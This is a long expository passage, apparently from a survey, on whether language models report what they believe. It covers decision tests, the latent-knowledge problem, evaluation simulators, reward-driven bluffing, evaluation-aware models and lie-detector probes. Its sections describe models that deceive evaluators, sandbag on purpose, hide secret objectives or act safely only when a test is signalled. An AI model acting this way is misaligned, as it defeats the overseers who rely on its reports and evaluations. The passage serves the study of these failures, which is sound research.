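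Random errors in a model's reports are enough to make it fail, so these failures don't show that the models were hiding anything. When the researchers repeated a question, the answers typically had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Suppose a model believes that one patient has a 20% chance of being ill and another a 60% chance, but sometimes states 40% for either. Its decision then helps to show which patient it is considering, so the model can fail.

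The models did better on monotonicity. In 9 of the 16 pairings, the choices clearly moved in the right direction at every step. In 6 others, the estimates were compatible with no movement at some step. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed. But if a model almost always defers, its choices barely vary, so the test reveals little about it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the same four tasks in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* and found that, in some settings, models almost always deferred.

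### Do the stated probabilities agree with each other?

Researchers can also check stated probabilities without looking at decisions, for example by changing the question in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* did this by telling the models that their answers would be scored with a proper scoring rule. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers changed about as much as they did when the same question was simply repeated. Llama's changed by about 22 percentage points, over twice their usual variation.

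Another test checks whether a model's stated probabilities follow the *law of iterated expectation*. Suppose a model says that 40% of patients like this one smoke, that smokers have a 50% chance of being ill and that non-smokers have a 20% chance. It should then give this patient a 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 32% chance of being ill. The language models generally violated this law by much more than a simple statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities did. The models that passed the decision tests more convincingly were not reliably better at this one. These results are compatible because an agent can act on every probability it states even if those probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

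### Are newer models more consistent?

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, on cases involving kidney disease, the party game Werewolf (in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf) and the results of social science experiments. Each domain had 500 cases, and for each case they asked for three probability judgements and 13 decisions. To allow for random errors in the reports, they treated every answer about a case as a noisy reading of one hidden number, the model's degree of belief.

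For the most capable models, the hidden number inferred from one group of answers predicted the other group well. When two cases had different answers, this number ranked them correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference. In the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

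Smolin and Wilder also checked for sufficiency and found that the remaining dependence between decisions and the truth was below 5% in relative terms for highly capable models. This is encouraging, but the figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 5%, because they used a different measure and conditioned on a belief inferred from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing. That belief can contain information that a stated probability would lack.

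Their work also suggests why answers from separate conversations disagree. They had two models reason about each case several times and state a probability several times after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A model that reasons afresh before its decision may therefore act on a different belief from the one it reported, even if both the report and the decision are sincere.

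### Telling the model what errors cost

An observer who knows more about a model's utility can test its stated probabilities more strictly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) assumes only that a model prefers more profit to less when it decides whether to accept contracts. It finds that models' decisions are approximately rational given the chances of success the models report.

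Other researchers specify a penalty for each kind of error in the prompt. If the penalty for a missed illness is four times that for a false alarm, a model should diagnose illness at 20%. Diagnosing it at a stated 10% would therefore expose the model that halves its reports, provided that models use the penalties they are given. An honest model that treated a missed illness as nine times as bad as a false alarm, whatever the prompt said, would also diagnose illness at 10%. This is a realistic possibility. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, found that capable models do change their advice on emergency patients when the stated penalties change. But Yamin, Tang and colleagues found that models often move only part of the way towards the stated penalties, or overshoot them. For GPT-5 at high reasoning, the penalties implied by its decisions moved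 in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings.

The same study shows that it is hard to change a model's belief without also changing its values. When the researchers added the model's own stated probability to the prompt, its decisions became more consistent, but it also deferred less, as if it now placed a higher penalty on deferring.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, set the penalty for each kind of error and know the correct probability, so they can measure separately the loss from stating a wrong probability and the loss from acting against the stated one. Suppose the penalty is 2 for a false alarm and 8 for a missed illness, and the true probability of illness is 30%. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for diagnosing illness and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 for ruling it out. A model that states 10% should rule illness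 out if it acts on that figure, which raises its expected penalty by 1. If it diagnoses illness anyway, it avoids that loss, which suggests that it acted on a better belief than the one it stated.

On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning and several Gemini and Claude models made no consequential errors in their probabilities or decisions. When GPT-5.5 was given the probability, it reliably chose the right action with reasoning on, but only 87% to 90% of the time with reasoning off. Sun and colleagues infer that when the reasoning version acts against its stated probability, it is probably using a different belief from the one it stated, rather than having trouble with the calculation.

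Smaller models are much less consistent. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six open models with up to 12 billion parameters. When the models were asked to answer without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they stated in the same response. Mentioning the costs also shifted the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, although the costs gave no information about the event.

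Fine-tuning greatly reduced both problems. The researchers trained each model to repeat the probability it had originally given and to choose the action that this probability implied. They never corrected the probability, so a model that started with distorted numbers would learn to act on them consistently. This training makes a model's decisions easier to predict from its reports, but it makes the agreement between them weaker evidence that the original reports were honest.

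## Can training on correct answers guarantee that a model reports what it believes?

Developers could try to train a model to report its beliefs. They can't see those beliefs, so they can't reward the model for reporting them accurately, but they can reward it for correct answers. The model then gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer it thinks most probable. However, developers can only reward correct answers to questions they can check, and they often most want answers to questions they can't check.

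### Two reporters with the same score

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes a plan for operating the vault's machinery and predicts what the security camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond is still there at the end. But under some plans, a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine, although the predictor could hardly have predicted it without representing the picture in some way.

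The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple plans, where people can tell what happened, and hope that it will also answer correctly about plans that nobody can follow. At least two reporters would get a perfect score in training:

- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
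- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

When the thief puts up the picture, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. The training data can't favour the translator, because both reporters give the same answers on that data. If people mislabel some of the training videos, the data favour the simulator, which copies their mistakes.

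### Truth and honesty in a causal diagram

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* using *causal influence diagrams*. These are causal diagrams with special nodes for an agent's decisions and for the utility that its training rewards. The arrows into a decision show what information the agent has when it decides.

One example is a model that reviews code. Let Y be whether a program is correct, and let D be the model's answer, either "correct" or "buggy". A human engineer, the *evaluator*, reads the program and gives a verdict E. The model's reward is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. If the engineer can't observe Y directly, Y is *latent* for the developers, and the diagram can't have an arrow from Y to the reward. Whether the program works can affect the reward only through the engineer's verdict. Y may be latent for the model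 too, but the model might be better at inferring it.

Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the world and another for what the agent believes about it. An answer is *truthful* if it is true in the world, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own diagram. A football referee who relies on a linesman with 99% accuracy will occasionally make an honest but false decision. So will a referee who wrongly suspects that the linesmen take bribes and so ignores their accurate reports.

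The first referee lacks information and the second has a bad model of the world. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent has neither problem, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The proof requires that the agent's observations determine the answer and that its regret be low enough under every change to the environment that Richens and Everitt's theorem covers. That theorem then limits the error in the agent's probabilities. The right answer has probability 1 under the true diagram, so an agent whose error is below one half must give it a probability above one half. The right answer is therefore also the agent's best guess.

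The proof assumes that agents make perfect use of what they know. A program's text might determine whether it has a bug, but a real model could still lack the computing power to find the bug. The result also has the same restrictions as Richens and Everitt's theorem.

If training always rewards the truth, even an agent that is often wrong does best by answering honestly. But this doesn't show what the agent will do when its answers aren't rewarded. Friedl and colleagues point out that a scoring rule only has to make honesty the best strategy for an agent whose goals are already fixed. Training, however, shapes the model's goals, and the developers want the model to stay honest after training ends.

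A training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* if two different goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation. "Say what is true" and "say what the evaluator will mark correct" are two such goals if the engineer makes no mistakes in training. Friedl and colleagues call an agent with the second goal an *evaluation simulator*, because the evaluator doesn't have to be a person. The table shows how agents with these two goals differ when both know whether each program works.

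| Program | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training: correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| In training: obvious bug | Buggy | Buggy | Buggy |
| After training: bug too subtle for the engineer | Correct | Buggy | Correct |

### What happens when the evaluator makes mistakes?

The first of the paper's two main theorems is that if the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward however the environment changes. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent sees, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth.

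Suppose the engineer misses 70% of bugs of a certain kind, and the model always recognises them. On each program with such a bug, the expected reward is 0.3 for answering "buggy" and 0.7 for answering "correct", so training rewards the dishonest answer. If the engineer misses only 40% of these bugs, the honest answer has the higher expected reward, 0.6, unless the model can predict which ones the engineer will miss. Random mistakes therefore do less damage than equally common predictable ones.

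The word "every" appears in the theorem because agents that do well under all changes to the environment have accurate beliefs. A model that has done well only in training might share the engineer's blind spot. It would call the same programs correct and earn the same reward, but it would believe its answers. An observer can't tell from the answers whether the model has a false belief or an unwanted goal, as with the traveller who kept setting out after the flood.

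The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In this case, a training strategy that is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof uses an agent that has accurate beliefs and whose only goal is to match the evaluator. The evaluator is always right in training, so the agent always gives the true answer and gets a perfect score. When the evaluator later makes a mistake, the agent gives the same false answer.

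The theorem shows that an indifferent strategy may produce the simulator, not that it will. The paper calls a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Developers therefore can't rule out the simulator from a perfect training score alone. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee honesty. But such a strategy need not be indifferent. For example, the usual training algorithm might reliably find honest agents first because they are simpler, though developers would need evidence of this beyond the training score.

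Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables. If they don't, it may be unclear what would count as an honest answer.

### Could something else favour the honest reporter?

Penalising complexity might favour the translator, because it needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours, while the human simulator needs a model of how people reason about everything in the vault. Christiano and colleagues argue that the dictionary could get longer as the predictor's concepts become less like ours, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Suppose, for illustration, that the model of human reasoning takes a million parameters. A dictionary for a predictor that represents rooms and objects might take 100,000, but one for a predictor that represents only atoms might take ten million. The penalty would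 favour the translator in the first case and the simulator in the second.

The developers could also penalise reporters that rely on the later stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to compute what happens to the diamond before it can compute what the camera will show, so a reporter that translates the predictor's beliefs can rely on earlier stages. But suppose a thief tampers with the camera first and only later decides whether to steal the diamond. The tampering settles what people will believe before the thief decides, so the penalty would favour a reporter that gives the answer people will believe.

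The researchers' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, then offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but it had a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. One popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI work out the predictor's internal state. The human simulator's answers add nothing to what is on the video, so they should be less useful. But a dishonest reporter could pass information to the second AI in code, through its answers to questions that people can't check.

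The organisation was looking for a method that works in the worst case, so these counterexamples only have to be conceivable. They show that none of the proposals is guaranteed to work, but they don't show that any would fail on a real model.

Labelling harder cases helps more predictably. Suppose someone plants subtle bugs in programs and labels them from their own knowledge. A model that simulates the engineer will mislabel these programs, but one that simulates the person who planted the bugs will label them correctly. Better labels therefore rule out simulators of weaker evaluators, but not a simulator of the best evaluator the developers used. Christiano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about using AI assistants to help people understand more of what is happening. Developers may still find better labels worthwhile, because a simulator of a better evaluator gives fewer wrong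 answers.

Both theorems are about training that rewards answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest also basing feedback on measurements inside the network, which could distinguish two agents that answer identically. The measurements would have to stay accurate on questions whose answers nobody can check. The talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* instead proposes training a "Scientist AI" to estimate the probability of a statement in ordinary language given all the data, even when the statement is about causes that nobody has observed. Friedl and colleagues write that their results apply to this kind of system too, even though it isn't meant to be an agent.

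### How does honesty generalise in practice?

Experiments can show what training tends to produce, though they can't guarantee that a model reports what it believes. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a version of the code-review problem. A model that answers "buggy" has to give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. No test can confirm that a program is correct, so the model receives a reward b whenever it answers "correct", whether or not that is true. On a buggy program, a model that bluffs by answering "correct" therefore always receives b. A model that honestly answers "buggy" receives r if its input makes the program fail, which happens with probability p.

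The simplest prediction is that the model stays honest if pr is greater than b. One coding model had a p of 0.735 before this training, so r would have to be more than 1.36 times b. The prediction held in one direction, because the model's honesty on the buggy programs ended above 20% in every run above the threshold. But too large a reward for answering "buggy" can lead a model to give that answer for correct programs. Two coding models did so for about half of the correct programs when pr was three times b.

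Another experiment used a logic task in which models decide whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. Bluffing meant claiming that it does without a valid proof. In one version, the expected reward for an honest attempt, pr, started at 0.95 times the reward for bluffing, b, so bluffing was slightly better at first. But the reward for a successful honest attempt, r, was about 1.23 times b, so honesty would become the better choice once the model's attempts succeeded more often. In all four runs with a checker, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In four other runs, honest answers received the same average reward at the start, but the rewards were random and didn't depend on whether the attempt was valid, and honesty collapsed in all four.

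On a harder version of the task, with pr at 0.92 times b, honesty did not fully recover in any of three runs with a checker and ended between 20% and 47%. A model whose attempts always worked would have earned about 39% more reward from honest answers than from bluffs. The theorems describe agents that earn the highest possible reward, but real training can leave a model bluffing even when honesty would eventually earn more. Training can also leave the model's knowledge intact, since in the easier version of the task the researchers could still read the truth from the model's activations after honesty had collapsed.

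If the evaluator's mistakes are predictable, developers can try telling the model about them. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a model to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was, which the model could read from a label. After training, the researchers gave the model a label it had never seen, for an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all. The model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels. Three of the nine training runs showed no real improvement.

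This method asks the model to simulate a perfect evaluator instead of trying to get rid of the evaluation simulator. That works for addition, where the model can learn how the evaluator's verdicts differ from the truth. On a question that nobody can check, what the model thinks a perfect evaluator would say might still differ from what the model believes. In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained models on politically biased articles. Accurate labels describing the bias raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the model had scored 82.0% before any of this training.

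Another approach, *peer prediction*, needs no correct labels. It rewards an answer according to how well it helps predict other models' answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), this recovered most of the accuracy that a model had lost when trained to deceive, even though the model doing the scoring was far smaller. Peer prediction could still fail if all the models simulated the same evaluator, because their answers would predict each other very well.

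There is also evidence that honesty can spread well beyond the questions used in training. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been right. They then gave it long tasks with an objective, such as booking only one airline's expensive flights, that it was told not to reveal. The original model always denied having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted having one, and almost never claimed to have one when it didn't.

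This result counts against a simulator of an evaluator who saw only the model's work. The researchers chose objectives that were hard to detect, so that evaluator would often have accepted a denial. But an evaluator who could also read the secret instruction would have marked the confession correct, so a simulator of that evaluator fits the result as well as an honest agent does. The instruction was written in the model's prompt, which makes it easier to report than a belief the model has inferred. Fine-tuning didn't make the model any less likely to carry out the hidden objective.

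Greater capability doesn't seem to make models more honest. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on real requests from scientists, found that models overclaimed in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 and a GPT-5.6 model had almost the same overall score, but they overclaimed in 32.6% and 9.7% of assessments, respectively. Some overclaims may be honest mistakes, so these figures measure truthfulness more directly than honesty.

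### What if the model can tell that it is being evaluated?

An evaluation simulator gives different answers when the evaluator can't recognise the truth. A model could also behave differently whenever it sees signs that nobody is evaluating it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as an identification problem. It calls a model *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on a signal correlated with being evaluated, such as the format of the prompt, even if the model doesn't understand what an evaluation is.

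The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The hypotheses under consideration include models that respond to the signal.
- Two of these hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every situation the evaluation covers, but different behaviour elsewhere.

Therefore, no test within that evaluation can separate the two hypotheses, however often the evaluator repeats it. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and the proof would still hold if the two models differed for a reason unrelated to evaluation. Evaluation awareness matters because it gives a reason to expect the difference to appear in ordinary use, where it does the most harm.

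Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid without falling into lava. One is always careful, while the other is careful only when it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a dangerous shortcut. In the evaluation, every bridge has guardrails, and in 100,000 runs each, the always-careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other failed 0.008%. When half of the layouts had no guardrails, the always-careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other failed 48.4%.

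The evaluator could tell the two agents apart by removing the guardrails and leaving the lava in place. This changes the signal but not the task, so if an agent's behaviour changes, it was responding to the signal. But the evaluator has to know which signal to change, and real models may respond to many.

A reworded signal can also fail to trigger the hidden behaviour. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to output one label when its instructions described an evaluation and a different label when they described ordinary use. The model did this perfectly with the original wording, but when the instructions described ordinary use in other words, it gave the second label once in 1,440 attempts. In most of the other attempts, it gave neither label. A tester who didn't know the exact wording would probably have concluded that the second behaviour didn't exist.

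The evaluator can instead try to make evaluation and use look the same. Let I be the information that everything the model sees gives it about which of the two it is in, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), when both are equally likely. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between evaluation and use by at most

√(2I).

If a yes-or-no signal let the model guess which of the two situations it was in with 55% accuracy, the mutual information, *I*, would be about 0.005 nats, and the model's behaviour could differ between them by at most 10 percentage points. If the model could do no better than chance, its behaviour would have to be the same in both.

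This bound limits the average difference in behaviour, so it is less reassuring about rare disasters. Suppose one request in 10,000 shows unmistakably that the model is in real use, and the model responds to every such request by doing something harmful. The overall difference in behaviour is only 0.01 percentage points, but a model that handles a million requests a day would cause harm about 100 times a day. Monitoring the model in use could reveal this if someone can recognise the harm. Santos-Grueiro argues that ruling out such behaviour in advance requires evidence from inside the model, but adds that researchers don't yet know how to tell whether an internal feature reflects a stable goal or only a response to the evaluation.

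## Do measurements inside the network settle what it believes?

A researcher with access to a network's internals can read its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, or edit them and see how the output changes. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the researcher can read that too. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this access makes up for the difficulty of using bets and scoring rules on a language model. Researchers can see and edit every number inside the model, and return it to exactly the same state before each test.

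### What a probe finds

A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, then revises the lists layer by layer. By the later layers, the list for the last word of "The earth orbits the sun" can contain information about the whole sentence. A *probe* is a small classifier that receives only this list and estimates, for example, the probability that the sentence is true. Researchers usually train it on sentences they have labelled true or false.

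Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported good results with such probes in 2023. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on Meta's open model LLaMA 30b. Their probes, trained on topics such as animals and cities, correctly classified 81–83% of statements about scientific facts. When they negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%.

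The probes had apparently learned something that coincides with truth in simple sentences but not in general. The table lists three properties a probe might have learned from sentences like the first two.

| Sentence | True | Commonly believed | True if we ignore any "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penguins can fly | No | No | No |
| Penguins cannot fly | Yes | Yes | No |
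| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | No | Yes | No |

Researchers can test a probe on negated sentences to see whether it ignores the word "not", and on popular misconceptions to see whether it tracks common belief. But they can only use sentences they already know to be true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that properties such as "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by scientists" will coincide with truth on nearly all of those sentences. The honest reporter and the human simulator were hard to tell apart for the same reason.

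Even a probe that is always right about the world might not report what the network believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster can make accurate predictions by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those predictions or use them when he buys shares. Training likewise rewards a probe for extracting accurate predictions from the activations, whether or not the network uses that information.

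A probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent signs of brain activity related to the people's emotions. In the paper's own test, a probe on BERT, an early language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance even after all of BERT's weights had been set at random. Random calculations can preserve information about which words a review contains, and a probe can learn which words are favourable. The paper recommends also running every probe on a randomised copy of the network, a control that eliminated some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller.

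### Consistency instead of labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a network knows without using any labels. They assumed that its representation of truth must be consistent, because a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that few other features would be. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), answers each question both "Yes" and "No" and feeds both versions to the network. It subtracts the average activations for each answer, to remove the effect of the word itself, and then trains a probe to minimise the average of

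[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}².

Here p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities the probe gives to the two versions. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. For example, a probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. One that always outputs 0.5 is consistent but has a loss of 0.25.

On average across five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration. When the researchers put wrong answers to other questions at the start of the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy on that model didn't fall. The probe seemed to have found the model's knowledge rather than its output.

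Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss can't justify that conclusion. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, so a probe that counts letters does as well as a perfect probe for truth. A second theorem covers less confident probes. We can turn any probe into one that reports any other property by replacing each output p with 1 − p on the questions where the two disagree. This leaves the loss unchanged, provided we first correct a bias in the original formula.

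These theorems show that such probes exist. They don't show that training will find them, or that a simple probe could compute the same outputs from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, and gave the prompts to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of them perfectly predicted which word had been added.

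In a more realistic test, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may not have represented an opinion at all, since checking whether two words in the prompt matched would have given the same results. In another test, Alice always misclassified companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes matched her wrong answers about companies and gave right answers about everything else. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

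Levinstein and Herrmann had found that, on plain statements and their negations, CCS reached a loss close to zero but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers they tested, the probes had mostly learned which sentences contained a negation. Requiring the probe to obey more of the laws of probability would rule out some wrong answers, but the probe could still track whether a statement is "true and commonly believed" instead of whether it is true, because the probabilities of that and its negation also add up to 1.

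Even when CCS finds truth, it doesn't measure degrees of belief. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, but one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty however unsure the network is. A proper scoring rule wouldn't do this, but using one requires the right answer.

### What would make a representation a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

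- *Accuracy*: it is usually right about things the model should know.
- *Coherence*: it roughly follows logic and probability, and doesn't change when someone rephrases the sentence.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, when deciding what to output.

Accuracy plays a role here similar to rational expectations in economics. Researchers assume that the model is right about easy questions, use those questions to find the representation, and then hope to read its false beliefs about other things. Uniformity allows that last step, and the early evidence for it was mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true statements from false ones could change when closely related statements were phrased negatively.

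The criterion of use rules out the forecaster's reversed predictions. To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can change it. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If we edit its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and it now recommends a newspaper, the representation was probably guiding its advice. But we can only expect this change if we assume that the model is trying to help. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs would also make a deceptive model more successful, but its output would be quite different. We therefore still need to know the model's goals to predict how editing a belief will change its output.

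Meeting all four criteria would be strong evidence that a representation is the model's own belief, but other representations could meet them too. For example, a representation of what a careful expert would say could be accurate, coherent and uniform, and the model would use it whenever it answered as an expert. This representation would differ from the model's own belief only where the model disagreed with the expert.

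### Whose belief is it?

Farquhar and colleagues argue that to predict text from the internet, a language model needs some representation of what different political groups, cultures and famous people think. Each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the model's own, so tests of consistency can't identify which set is the model's.

The problem is especially clear when a model plays a character. Suppose a user asks a model to speak as a medieval doctor, and it says that bleeding cures fevers. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) distinguishes three explanations of such cases: the persona makes the model lie, the persona changes what the model believes, or the model is only acting.

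*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports results from a truth probe trained on plain statements and then applied in the chat format. The probe ranked a random true statement above a random false one 92% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B and 99% of the time for Qwen 3 8B. Another probe, for what people in a particular era believed, used a direction in the activations almost perpendicular to the truth probe's. The network therefore seems to keep information about truth separate from information about what a character would accept. The paper cautions that its truth probe might track how likely or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. Finding both signals also doesn't show which one guides the model when it acts in character.

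Researchers can avoid the problem by defining belief as something they can measure. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what its assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. But if the assistant is a character that the network plays, researchers who use this definition are measuring that character's beliefs.

### How do researchers know what the model believes?

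To test whether a probe detects lies, researchers need examples in which they already know what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) checks whether a model's beliefs stay consistent across related questions, and finds that larger models pass more often. The check excludes answers that depend on the wording of a question, but a model that consistently simulated its evaluator would also pass.

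Other researchers train models to hide something. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) explain in *Did you lie?* why this can fail. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might have learned the response as a reflex. They examined seven families of openly available models trained to hide things, and found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

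They therefore trained 13 new models in which they could check the belief more carefully. One kind secretly assumes that the user is female, or male, but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly at maths questions in English. The secret appears in these models' written reasoning, and the researchers discarded any test response where it didn't appear clearly.

Since the researchers had trained the models to write this reasoning, they also looked for signs of the belief in new situations. For example, they asked the models to translate a sentence into French, where its grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models with a gender secret assumed the expected gender in 60% of such tests when built on the older base model and 78% when built on the newer one. The models that hid their maths ability reasoned about hiding it on 94% of new maths questions.

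The researchers then tested lie detectors on these models and on models they had simply prompted to lie. The scores below are medians of *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector labels as lies and the share of honest answers it labels as honest. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| What the detector examines | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
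| Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The probe that examines activations during the answer detected more about trained lies than its score suggests. It still rated a random lie higher than a random honest answer about 75% of the time, so part of its failure came from the threshold for calling something a lie, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations. The "did you lie?" probe worked well when the researchers prompted a model to keep the gender secret, so its lower score on trained models probably reflects the training.

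Cooney and colleagues accept that their method is circular. To test a lie detector, they must first show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a way of detecting the lie. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method can expose. They conclude that current detectors may be useful alongside other evidence, but can't justify, for example, 95% confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

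Truth probes have other limits as lie detectors. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that some models can reliably deceive people with misleading statements that aren't false. Even a perfect probe for false statements would not flag these. A probe with only two categories must also label every statement true or false, even when the network has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use a probe with more categories.

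### Asking another model to read the activations

A probe answers one question, which the researcher chooses in advance. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations and answers any question about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples, including questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after some activations.

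They tested the oracles on models with secrets that other researchers had planted by fine-tuning. In one test, each model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In a test with secret instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. The secrets never appeared in readable form in the text the models had processed, so the oracle couldn't have found them just by working out what the text said.

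Other successes might not depend on what the model believes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer as any reader of that text would. If the text says that an engineer judged a bridge safe, the oracle might answer that the model thinks the bridge is safe, whether or not the model trusts the engineer.

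A model also may not always believe the secret it was trained to hold. Karvonen and colleagues used a set of models, some of them trained to treat the user as a particular gender. Cooney and colleagues tested a model from the same set that was supposed to assume users were female, and found that it assumed they were male in 23% of tests. An oracle that names the planted gender has recovered what the researchers tried to teach, which might not be what the model believes in that conversation.

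### Many explanations for one network

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain how a network computes its outputs. They look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces a given behaviour by itself, and for an algorithm the circuit carries out. If several algorithms fit equally well, one of them might include a step that looks like a belief while another doesn't.

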